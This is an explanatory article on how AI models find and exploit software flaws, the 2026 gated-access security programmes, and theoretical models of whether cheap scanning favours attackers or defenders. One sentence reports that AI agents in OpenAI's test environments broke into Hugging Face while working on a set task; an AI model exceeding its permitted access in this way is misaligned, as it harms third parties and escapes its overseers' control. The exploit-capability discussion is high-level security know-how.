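# AI vulnerability scanning and the balance between attack and defence in software security

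## How software flaws are found, fixed and exploited, and what AI has changed

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner does not allow, such as hand over private files or run a stranger's commands. Almost every large program contains some. Attackers look for flaws they can use to break into computers, while the people who write and run software try to find and remove them first. For decades this search required expertise that few people had. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do much of it, and during 2026 the leading AI companies began to offer models that find flaws cheaply and in large numbers. Both attackers and defenders can use them, and it is not obvious which side gains more.

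A pure software vulnerability is a flaw in the code itself. Attackers can also get in by stealing passwords, taking advantage of careless settings, tampering with hardware or a supplier's products, or tricking or bribing staff. A bug class is a set of software flaws with the same root cause, such as errors in how a program handles memory. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted before the newest models appeared that most of the flaws researchers discover each year are variants of known patterns, and that new classes are rare. That suits language models, which are good at spotting familiar patterns in very large amounts of text.

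### The life of one flaw

By August 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had used one of its models to study V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the model found a place where V8 wrongly skipped a safety check. The flaw went through the same stages as most reported flaws.

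A software flaw begins when a programmer makes a mistake in the code and nobody notices. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to prepare a fix. Flaws can stay unknown for decades. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that one of the company's models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. Until someone discovers a flaw, neither attackers nor defenders gain anything from it.

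People find flaws by reading code, by running tools that check code for known danger signs (static analysis), and by fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program vast numbers of unusual inputs and watching for failures. Fuzzing takes little effort because it doesn't require much understanding of the program, but it catches only the failures that its inputs happen to trigger. Anthropic reported that its model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used tool for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

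An attacker who discovers a zero-day can use it against every computer that runs the software, even fully updated ones, until someone notices. Other protections, such as tight permissions and isolated networks, may limit how far the attacker gets. Whoever finds a zero-day can also sell it. Governments and criminal groups buy them, and the most valuable fetch millions of dollars.

A defender who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and keeps the details secret, commonly for up to 90 days, while the maker prepares a fix. OpenAI's researchers checked the V8 finding and reported it to Google this way. During the wait, any attacker who has found the same flaw independently can keep using it. Overlap, or rediscovery, is the share of flaws found by one party that another party also finds, and much of the argument about AI and security depends on how large it is.

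Google then wrote a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. It listed the flaw as CVE-2026-15903 in the public catalogue of known flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Patching is hard because the programmer has to understand the root cause and close every path that leads to it, without slowing the program down or breaking something else. A common error, according to CSET, is to block only the attack that the finder demonstrated, which leaves the underlying mistake open to slightly different attacks.

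Once the maker publishes a patch, defenders who install it are safe from that flaw. Those who have not installed it are at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the program before and after the change and work out what the maker repaired, often before users update. The flaw is now an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability that can still be exploited on systems that have not been updated. A home user's browser may update itself overnight, but a large organisation may have to test the new version first, or may not know which of its products contain the faulty component. Attackers again have the advantage over these slower defenders, and they no longer have to find the flaw themselves.

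Most cyberattacks probably use known flaws of this kind. The US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and is far shorter than the CVE catalogue. A flaw stops mattering once somebody has updated or switched off the last vulnerable copy, which may never happen if nobody maintains the software.

### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

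An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or control. Many flaws never yield an exploit, because an attacker cannot reach the faulty code or because other protections block the attack. The V8 flaw gave control only inside an enclosure that Google had built around the engine's memory. Escaping the enclosure required a second flaw, which OpenAI's model also found.

An attack therefore needs two skills, and AI models acquired them at different speeds. CSET observed that models could already write exploits for simple flaws in web applications, which often take only a few lines, but could not exploit the more intricate memory flaws in browsers and operating systems in one unaided attempt. Models have since passed that limit. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of cyber skill, most of them tests of building exploits, into a single index. In *Are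 Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the OpenBSD and FFmpeg findings, was about seven months ahead of the existing trend on that index when it appeared in April 2026, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

Epoch AI was less sure about discovery. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations jumped when the model arrived, but so did spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw that someone has already identified is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so AISLE's result is not conclusive, but it suggests that by mid-2026 the ability to discover flaws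 had spread further than the ability to exploit them.

Skill at building exploits makes an AI model more dangerous, but it also helps defenders. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and running it again after the repair shows whether the patch stops that attack, though others may still succeed. Epoch AI attributed Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms, which saves defenders a lot of wasted checking, partly to its skill at building exploits. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies that tried the model, also found that it could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. This helped them decide which minor flaws to repair.

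### What an AI scan does

In an AI scan, a model works as an agent, using software tools in a series of steps and choosing each step based on the result of the last. It reads the code and picks out places that might contain a flaw. It then builds a copy of the program in an isolated environment and tests each suspected flaw, often by writing and running a fuzzer aimed at that part of the code. The model discards the suspected flaws that fail the test and writes up the rest. The older tools are still used, but the model now sets them up and interprets their results, which used to take an expert.

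Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a scanning product that reports each finding with a standard category of weakness, ratings of confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch.

The cost of a scan depends mostly on how much text the model reads and writes. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token budget is the number of tokens a model may read and write on a task, and it serves as a measure of how long the model runs. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Prices for its successor, Mythos 5.2, start at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The price of a given token budget therefore fell by about two thirds within the same year, while the model improved.

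### From automated tools to restricted models

Automation in this field is older than language models. Fuzzing became routine in the 2010s, and in 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which computers found, exploited and repaired flaws in specially written programs without human help. Doing the same with ordinary software was much harder. As late as February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimated that AI agents could reliably complete only programming tasks that take a person up to about half an hour. It also noted, citing AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI tools in their operations.

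On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because it could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. Instead, its Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, which look after code that anyone may use and inspect. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's analysis supports Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws but leaves its claim about finding them partly open. In June the programme added about 150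 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

OpenAI answered with Daybreak in May (The Hacker News, 2026). CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presents it as a more open but still gated alternative to Anthropic's approach. Daybreak combines OpenAI's models with its coding agent, Codex, in a repeating cycle: list the systems an organisation runs, find and confirm flaws in them, assign each flaw to somebody, patch it and check the result. Since August it has had two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security research, including building exploits. OpenAI is also offering $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks,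 nonprofits and maintainers of open-source projects (OpenAI, *Daybreak*).

The restricted models differ from the public ones more in their safeguards than in their underlying ability. In OpenAI's own test of requests for advanced offensive work, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95.0% and the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol only 1.5%. Most of that gap came from refusals. When OpenAI tested the two on building exploits for V8, the general-purpose model did better in the standard setting. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations, and Claude Fable 5.2, for everyone, are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. The barrier between attackers and the strongest models therefore consists of refusals, monitoring and identity checks. Defenders keep their head start as long as that barrier holds and nobody releases an equally capable model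 without one.

By late 2026 all three leading American developers had similar arrangements. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in September and offers it to vetted defenders without its cyber restrictions. In October Anthropic made Glasswing part of a broader scheme with three levels of access, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of the year, to a small group of approved customers. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers had used the model to find dozens of serious new flaws in the Firefox browser and hundreds in the core of the Linux operating system, both of which specialists had inspected for years.

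OpenAI places GPT-6 Cyber in the highest category of its cyber risk scale, as it had already done with the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task they had been set. However, Riley (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. Some software can therefore resist the best current models, at least under test conditions.

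### Two questions about a limited supply

All this searching has not yet made computers much safer. When Anthropic (2026) launched a further defence programme in October, it wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. It might still do so, because any one version of a program contains a limited amount of code, and so a limited number of flaws, and each complete repair leaves one fewer.

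If the flaws are finite, more capable models and larger token budgets could favour either attackers or defenders. Security researchers call this the offence-defence balance, meaning how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. A maker can scan a program and repair what turns up before releasing it, while an attacker needs only one usable flaw that the maker missed. Defenders' repairs deprive attackers of usable flaws if both sides tend to find the same ones, but do attackers little harm if they find different ones. Programmers, and now AI models, also keep adding new code with new mistakes in it. A scan that finds nothing does not prove that no flaws remain. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out any general procedure that could decide, for every possible program, whether it contains a path to an unsafe state, although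 people can prove particular programs free of particular kinds of flaw.

The other question is whether a state with far more computing power than anyone else would still benefit from searching for flaws in widely used software after cheap scans had removed most of them. It could pay for searches that nobody else can afford and keep the results secret. The remaining flaws might be unusually valuable, since few others could find and report them. Or they might be so few, and so hard to turn into exploits, that the state would do better to spend its money on stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and n-days that slow defenders have not patched.

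## Theoretical arguments: who gains when the number of flaws is limited

Security researchers disagreed about whether finding software flaws did any good long before AI could find them. In 2004, Eric Rescorla's paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* asked whether the effort made anyone safer. Reporting a flaw leads to a patch, which alerts attackers while many users take months to install it. If the finder had kept quiet and nobody else had found the flaw, no attacks would have followed.

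Rescorla turned this into a test. Reporting a flaw leads to some public damage, from attacks on people who have not yet installed the patch. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless a criminal finds the same flaw later, which happens with probability r. Society then suffers a period of secret attacks, followed by the same public damage once the attacks come to light. Reporting reduces the total only if

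r × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage

Suppose public damage would be $100 million and secret attacks would add $20 million. Reporting reduces expected damage only if the chance of rediscovery, r, is above 83%. r depends on how many flaws the program contains. If there are few, finders keep coming across the same ones. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, r is close to zero and almost every report does more harm than good.

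Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking, using records up to May 2003 from a public database. If repairs were using up the flaws, people should have found fewer in each release as it aged. He studied four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no reliable decline. The reading most favourable to depletion gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years, but he could not rule out a constant supply. He also had no separate measure of how hard people were searching, so growing effort could have hidden a real decline.

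Slow depletion did not justify reporting flaws either. Even if criminals would eventually rediscover every flaw, people would rather suffer the damage later than now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by a criminal does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a friendly researcher. At a rate of 12%, it must do at least 52% more. Rescorla doubted that secret attacks did that much extra harm, because they tend to become known, by one estimate within about a month.

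He limited the argument to the routine publication of new examples of familiar mistakes, and said that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. He also accepted that the calculation changes if a maker can repair flaws without revealing them. AI scanning before release lets makers do this, because a flaw fixed before release needs no public patch that could reveal it.

### Few flaws or many

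Rescorla's estimate of r assumed that people find flaws in random order. In a mailing-list exchange that June, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question and had been studied too little.

In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier considered whether the US government should keep software flaws secret for use in spying. If flaws are sparse, every repair helps, because it probably removes one that China or a criminal group has found or soon will. If they are plentiful, the American and Chinese collections will hardly overlap, so fixing the flaws in one does little to reduce the other. Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were easier to find than others, which makes two searchers more likely to find the same flaw than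 if all were equally easy to find. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for its first two years, and then two researchers working separately found it within two days of each other. Schneier concluded that governments should disclose almost everything they find.

Dan Geer (2014), then security chief of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, argued in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but makes no detectable difference if there are six thousand. Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all. It could offer ten times any rival bid and publish whatever it bought, which would make other countries' secret stockpiles of flaws worthless. If flaws were plentiful, the same policy would only raise costs for taxpayers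 and software makers.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Intensive research can secure a particular product, such as the Chrome browser, because any one product has a limited number of flaws. But there is an enormous amount of code in the world, and people keep writing more, so fixing the flaws in one program can make little difference to an attacker who is free to choose another.

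Even plentiful flaws may do little harm if few people can exploit them. Geer (2019) cited the security researcher Dave Aitel's view that the scarce resource is people who can turn flaws into weapons. AI models that write exploits weaken this protection, even if they leave the number of flaws unchanged.

### Why a better tool may help neither side

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. He was writing about whether publishing a program's source code makes it safer, but the reasoning applies to any tool that both sides can use.

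Anderson explained the reasoning in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Testers find the most obvious flaws first. Ten minutes of work might turn up a flaw that appears every ten minutes on average, and finding the next might take half an hour. In a large program, random variation averages out, and the chance that the next test exposes a flaw falls roughly as K/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on the initial quality of the code. The next flaw therefore takes about ten times as long to find after ten times as much testing.

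If both sides get a tool that works ten times as fast, defenders do ten times as much testing, which makes the remaining flaws ten times as hard to find. The attacker also searches ten times as fast, so the two changes cancel out and the attacker finds new flaws at the same rate as before.

Anderson's proof assumes that there are enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, that flaws are independent and discovered at random, and that they are repaired immediately. He did not think real software met these conditions. He compared his result to the economic theorem that all well-designed auctions raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions raise very different sums, and the theorem is useful for identifying which conditions to examine. He named slow patching, new code and related flaws among the conditions that upset the balance in software. For example, a newly discovered class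 of bugs may help attackers until defenders build tools that remove the whole class.

### Why more searching may favour attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides spend more on the search. They counted zero-days that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Let N be the number of flaws in the defender's software, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. The attacker's expected stock of zero-days is

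A × (N − D) / N

The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share of flaws the defender has missed. It relies on the simplifying assumptions that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and that each extra unit of effort finds one more flaw until none remain.

If attacker and defender spend equal amounts on finding flaws, and both raise their spending from zero, the attacker gains at first because the two sides have found few flaws, and mostly different ones. The number of flaws that only the attacker has found peaks when each side has found half of the total. After that, more searching by both sides reduces this number because the defender has missed so few flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

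The same formula gives the number of flaws an attacker must find to expect one zero-day, meaning a flaw that the defender missed. In a program with 100 flaws, that number is two if the defender has found 50, ten if the defender has found 90, and 100 if the defender has found 99. A defender who goes from 90 to 99 therefore finds only 10% more flaws but forces the attacker to find ten times as many.

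Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in ground warfare. An army that can guard only half of a border gets much less than half the benefit of guarding all of it, because the invader goes through the gap. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany attacked there in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever a defender can eventually cover every point of attack and fully covering a point is enough to hold it.

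They also replied to Rescorla that his doubts were reasonable at low levels of effort, when the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but not once defenders find most of the flaws that exist. They treated better automated tools as an increase in effort on both sides and called the short-run effect ambiguous. More effort helps attackers at first, but the two sides may find more of the same flaws with automated tools than with human experts, which helps defenders. Over the long run, they expected defence to gain a decisive advantage if the tools let defenders find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

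Whether Anderson's balance or Garfinkel and Dafoe's eventual defensive advantage holds depends on how hard the hardest flaws are to find. Suppose a program has ten easy flaws, ten that take ten times as much searching, ten that take a hundred times as much, and so on. Each time both sides multiply their effort by ten, they clear one group and start on the next. If they search independently, the attacker holds about three flaws that the defender lacks until no harder group is left, and only then does that number fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe are right that it eventually falls despite diminishing returns, but the fall may begin only after more searching than any defender will do. A limited number of flaws therefore favours defence only if defenders can fund the search for the hardest ones, so the cost of extra searching matters.

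### An illustration with a hundred flaws

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin, who worked with Epoch AI on its analysis of Mythos Preview, applied this reasoning to the models of 2026. An attacker's arsenal is the set of flaws it has found that defenders have not. When finding flaws depended on scarce experts, each side examined a small part of the code and few of their discoveries overlapped, so attackers kept most of what they found. Fuzzing did not change this much, because it takes skilled work to set up and much important code has had little of it. AI scans are easy to apply to whole programs, and attackers would have no zero-days left if defenders eventually found everything.

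A hypothetical program has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share p of them. The attacker finds any given flaw with probability p and the defender misses it with probability 1 − p, so on average the attacker knows about 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defender has missed.

| Share each side finds | Average number only the attacker has | Chance the attacker has at least one | Average number usable against a system that never updates |
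|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | almost 100% | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | almost 100% | 99 |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | almost 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% | almost 100 |

The attacker has nine private flaws both when each side finds a tenth of the total and when each finds nine tenths. Between those points, better tools for both sides first strengthen the attacker and then weaken it. When each side finds 99%, the attacker has an average of one private flaw, which may be all that an attack requires, and has at least one nearly two times out of three. Defenders have to find 99.9% to reduce that chance to about one in ten.

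Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. In this illustration, an attacker who searched equally well but independently would still have 16 to 21 of every 100 flaws to use. If the guess is right, defenders of that code are past the worst point but still far from leaving the attacker with none.

Layers of protection improve the defender's odds. An attack on a browser, like the one on V8, may need a separate flaw for each of two layers. Suppose each layer has 100 flaws and the attacker needs a private one in both. If each side's search finds 99% of the flaws, the second layer lowers the attacker's chance of success from 63% to about 40%. If each finds 99.9%, the chance falls from about 10% to about 1%. More software improves the attacker's odds, which is Errata Security's point about the quantity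 of code. If each side finds 99.9% of the flaws, an attacker who can choose among ten programs with 100 flaws each has a 63% chance of having at least one private flaw.

An attacker who searches harder gains most when the defender has missed many flaws. If there are 100 flaws and the defender has found 50, an attacker who goes from finding half of all the flaws to finding every one doubles the number that only it knows about, from 25 to 50. If the defender has found 99, even a perfect search gives the attacker only one. In this model, the attacker can't gain more flaws than the defender has missed, however much computing power it uses.

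### Shared models, head starts and late patches

Chauvin expects an attacker and a defender who scan the same code with the same model to find many of the same flaws. Suppose the code has 100 flaws, and the two scans always agree on 80 of them and are independent on the other 20. If each side finds half the flaws, the attacker has on average 5 that the defender has missed, compared with 25 if the scans were fully independent. If each side finds 99%, the chance that the attacker has at least one such flaw falls from 63% to 18%. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise found that correlated discoveries favour the defender.

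Unequal difficulty has a similar effect. If each side finds 90% of 50 easy flaws and 10% of 50 hard ones, each still finds half the total, but the attacker is left with nine flaws the defender missed, instead of the 25 expected if all were equally hard to find. This supports Schneier's argument that finders can overlap even when flaws are plentiful. We can only learn how much they overlap in practice from records of real discoveries.

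Attackers can reduce the overlap on purpose. Chauvin observes that they already concentrate on parts of programs that defenders do not fuzz. In the example where each side finds half the flaws, an attacker who managed to look only where the defender had not would keep all 50 flaws it found. Defenders who use the same model also share the same blind spots. Two scans may agree perfectly because both missed the same ten flaws, which an attacker with a different or better model can then find.

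A head start changes how long attackers can use what they find. If defenders scan first and repair 90 of 100 flaws, an attacker with equal but independent skill finds nine of the remaining ten. If the attacker scans first, it can use 90 flaws until the defenders catch up, and nine after that. The attacker ends up with nine in both cases, but scanning first gives it 81 more to use in the meantime. If both sides use the same model, the difference is greater, because a defender who scans first may leave the attacker nothing to find. This is the argument for scanning before release and for giving selected defenders early access to new models.

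All these figures assume that a flaw disappears once the defender finds it. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that repair is now the bottleneck, because makers find more flaws than they fix before a product ships. Suppose a defender finds 99 of the 100 flaws but repairs only 60% of them. An attacker who finds 99% of all the flaws then has about 40 usable ones instead of one. Sistany thinks even this calculation is too optimistic, because makers start with the problems that are easiest to fix. The flaws they postpone often lie deep in a product's design, in parts that many others depend on, and tend to be valuable to an attacker, though some very dangerous memory flaws are easy to fix. A company's list of known but unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing.

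More searching by defenders can leave users who install patches late worse off. The last column of the table counts every flaw that either side has found, because it assumes that attackers can work out from each published patch what it repaired. An attacker can use 19 flaws against a system that never updates when each side finds 10%, and 99 when each finds 90%. A scan that protects companies that update promptly therefore also helps attackers against those that don't. Rescorla had already noted that the case for disclosure would be weaker if attackers could turn patches into attacks faster.

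Until now, a shortage of labour has limited this damage. Chauvin notes that about 4,000 of the flaws published in 2025 were rated critical, while the KEV catalogue of exploited flaws grew by only about 240. He attributes most of that gap to attackers' lack of time and expects AI-written exploits to close it. He therefore forecasts a rough transition in 2026 and 2027, when old flaws will come to light faster than users install patches, but expects finding zero-days to favour defence eventually.

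Some organisations may never reach the part of the curve that favours defenders. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that the theory assumes defenders respond to the threat by spending more. Many companies run old software, employ few security staff and delay patches, partly because attackers have not thought these companies worth attacking. Under the formula, if the defender finds no flaws, the attacker keeps every flaw the attacker finds. Better models then help only the attacker, however few flaws there are.

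### Whether the supply really runs out

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the clearest claim that a limited number of flaws favours defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published it after repairing 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It concludes, "The defects are finite, and we are entering a world where we can finally ..." Any program that stays unchanged has a finite number of flaws, so the important part of the claim is that defenders can find them all.

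Mozilla's reason is that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether each part works correctly. The browser is complex, but people can still understand its mistakes. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but the model could not, and the model had found nothing that an elite researcher could not have found. Previously, automated tools missed some flaws that people could find, so an attacker could profit by spending months of expert work on finding one. If machines can now find everything people can, and do it cheaply, attackers lose that advantage.

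The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Mozilla can judge only the flaws that somebody has shown it, which excludes any that both experts and Mythos Preview missed. Researchers have since used GPT-6 Cyber to find dozens of additional serious flaws in Firefox, so the earlier scans did not find everything. But a few dozen new finds would also be consistent with a shrinking number of remaining flaws.

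Chauvin gives another reason to think the supply of flaws is limited. Severe flaws are often easy to spot for anyone who looks for them in the right piece of code. Mythos Preview found so many partly because nobody had searched most of that code for flaws before, and later models won't have that advantage. Chauvin therefore expects no future model to find as many old flaws. He makes exceptions for certain memory errors, flaws that depend on the exact timing of events inside a program, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. He is least sure how difficult the cryptographic ones can get. These exceptions matter because an attacker doesn't need many flaws.

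In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) proposed a way to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked frogs turn up in a second catch. Two independent security teams could compare their lists of flaws in the same way. If one finds 41 flaws, the other finds 62, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 41 × 62 / 6, or about 420.

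The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and it can be badly misleading when that is wrong. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, each team would find 50 and they would share 41, giving an estimate of 61 flaws when there are actually 100. Two scans with the same model would produce even more similar lists, making the search look almost finished. Agreement between scans is therefore weak evidence that a program is free of flaws, unless the scans use very different methods.

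Even a complete search would cover only the current version of a program. Anderson expected new code to be the main influence on a program's reliability in the long run, and thought that new flaws might roughly offset the repairs in each cycle. If every release adds ten flaws and a scan catches nine before the program ships, one new flaw gets through each time, however thoroughly the maker has cleaned up the old code. Murphy and Stone note that bug fixes and security improvements also sometimes introduce flaws. If one repair in twenty did so, fixing 99 flaws would create about five new ones, more than the single flaw the search had missed. Scanning each patch before release would catch some of these, so the argument for defence still holds, but makers have to keep scanning indefinitely.

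AI may also change how much code there is to defend. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, CSET researcher Lohn (2025) considered 66 published arguments about cyber conflict and concluded that no single answer covers them all. He expects "a larger number of more complex products to defend", although AI may also help people design systems with fewer weaknesses. Mozilla argues that the supply of flaws is finite, but warns that if AI writes so much of a program that people can no longer understand it, the complexity of its flaws could grow as fast as the ability to find them. Mozilla's argument therefore depends on developers keeping their code understandable.

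Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, imagines people asking an AI to write a program for a single task and deleting it afterwards. Such programs are generally full of flaws today, partly because their users know little about security. They may still be hard to attack, because an outsider usually has no copy to study and a program that exists for an afternoon gives an attacker little time. That protection disappears if people leave the programs running for years or share them in public libraries.

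Schneier thinks defenders could gain the advantage in new software if AI learns to write secure code and scanning becomes a normal part of development. He is less confident about older products, especially internet-connected devices that nobody maintains or that cannot accept updates. He also leaves open how many flaws there are and whether AI will find the subtle ones.

If AI clears out the obvious flaws, Schneier expects the remaining ones to take more computing power to find and to be worth more to whoever finds them. Defenders could share the cost of the computing, since one discovery can protect everyone who uses the program. Attackers could spread their costs too, by using one flaw against many victims. Schneier expects attackers to look for flaws that nobody else can find, as the major intelligence agencies already do.

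## What longer runs and more computation buy

Defenders can spend more on finding the last few flaws in a program in several ways. They can use a more capable model, which may recognise mistakes that an older one would miss however long it ran. They can give the same model a larger token budget, so it can follow an idea further and correct its own errors. Or they can run the same model many times in parallel and keep everything the runs find. These methods have different limits, but accounts of what AI can do with more computation often mix them up.

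The return on parallel runs is easy to calculate. If one run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, at least one of five runs will succeed 83% of the time. If the model cannot do the task at all, extra runs only increase the cost. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so repeated runs usually help less than this calculation predicts.

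### What more machines buy in fuzzing

The clearest measurement of diminishing returns predates AI scanning and comes from *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020). The study ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. The largest test covered 263 programs for six hours each and repeated every run four times. Another used 25 programs with known vulnerabilities and repeated every run 20 times. A third ran six programs for 96 hours or longer.

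Böhme and Falk estimated the results for thousands of machines by rescaling the times in their records, rather than by running that many machines. They assumed that twice as many machines would try twice as many inputs per minute. This ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so real returns would be somewhat worse than their figures.

Finding the same flaws faster took proportionally more machines. On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would expose in under a minute what one machine exposed in five hours and forty minutes. But each additional flaw found in the same amount of time required multiplying the number of machines. When Böhme and Falk plotted the number of extra vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines, a straight line explained at least 97% of the variation.

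Longer runs bring diminishing returns because some flaws are much rarer than others. If a random input triggers a particular flaw with probability q, the chance that n inputs trigger it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^n. That chance stays close to zero until n approaches 1/q, then climbs quickly towards one. Doubling the number of inputs therefore finds only the next group of rarer flaws, because the fuzzer has already found the common ones. Anderson's rule that the chance of finding a new flaw falls as K/t gives the same pattern. Testers expect to find K × ln 2 new flaws between time t and time 2t, however large t is.

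Suppose each doubling of effort adds ten new flaws. Eight times the effort is three doublings, so it adds thirty. If the first scan costs $10,000 and cost grows in proportion to effort, each new flaw costs $1,000 in the first doubling, $2,000 in the second and $4,000 in the third.

| Total effort | Total cost | Flaws found beyond the first scan | Cost of each of the last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 0 | – |
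| 2 | $20,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
| 8 | $80,000 | 30 | $4,000 |
| 64 | $640,000 | 60 | $32,000 |
| 1,024 | $10.24 million | 100 | $512,000 |

Few software makers would pay $512,000 to find one ordinary flaw, but some buyers would pay at least that much for an especially valuable one. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite a broker that offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. That price was for a reliable, exclusive means of attack, which takes much more than finding a flaw.

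Anthropic's token prices fell by about two thirds during 2026, so everyone can buy about three times as many tokens for the same money. In this example, that is enough to find about sixteen more flaws.

The straight line can't continue forever if the number of flaws is limited, and it did not always hold in the experiments. Three of the six programs in the longest test gained even less from extra machines than the line predicts. On Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. But on libxml2, a widely used library for reading structured documents, progress suddenly sped up. Böhme and Falk kept that test going for three months and found two straight stretches, so a search that has slowed down may still have more to find.

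### Whether language models follow the same curve

Language models read code and reason about it, so they might not follow a curve measured on random inputs. The best evidence on how they perform with larger budgets comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its shorter tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

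AISI and the security company Irregular raised the budgets on such tasks well above the usual limits, to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A low limit can therefore hide what a model can do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

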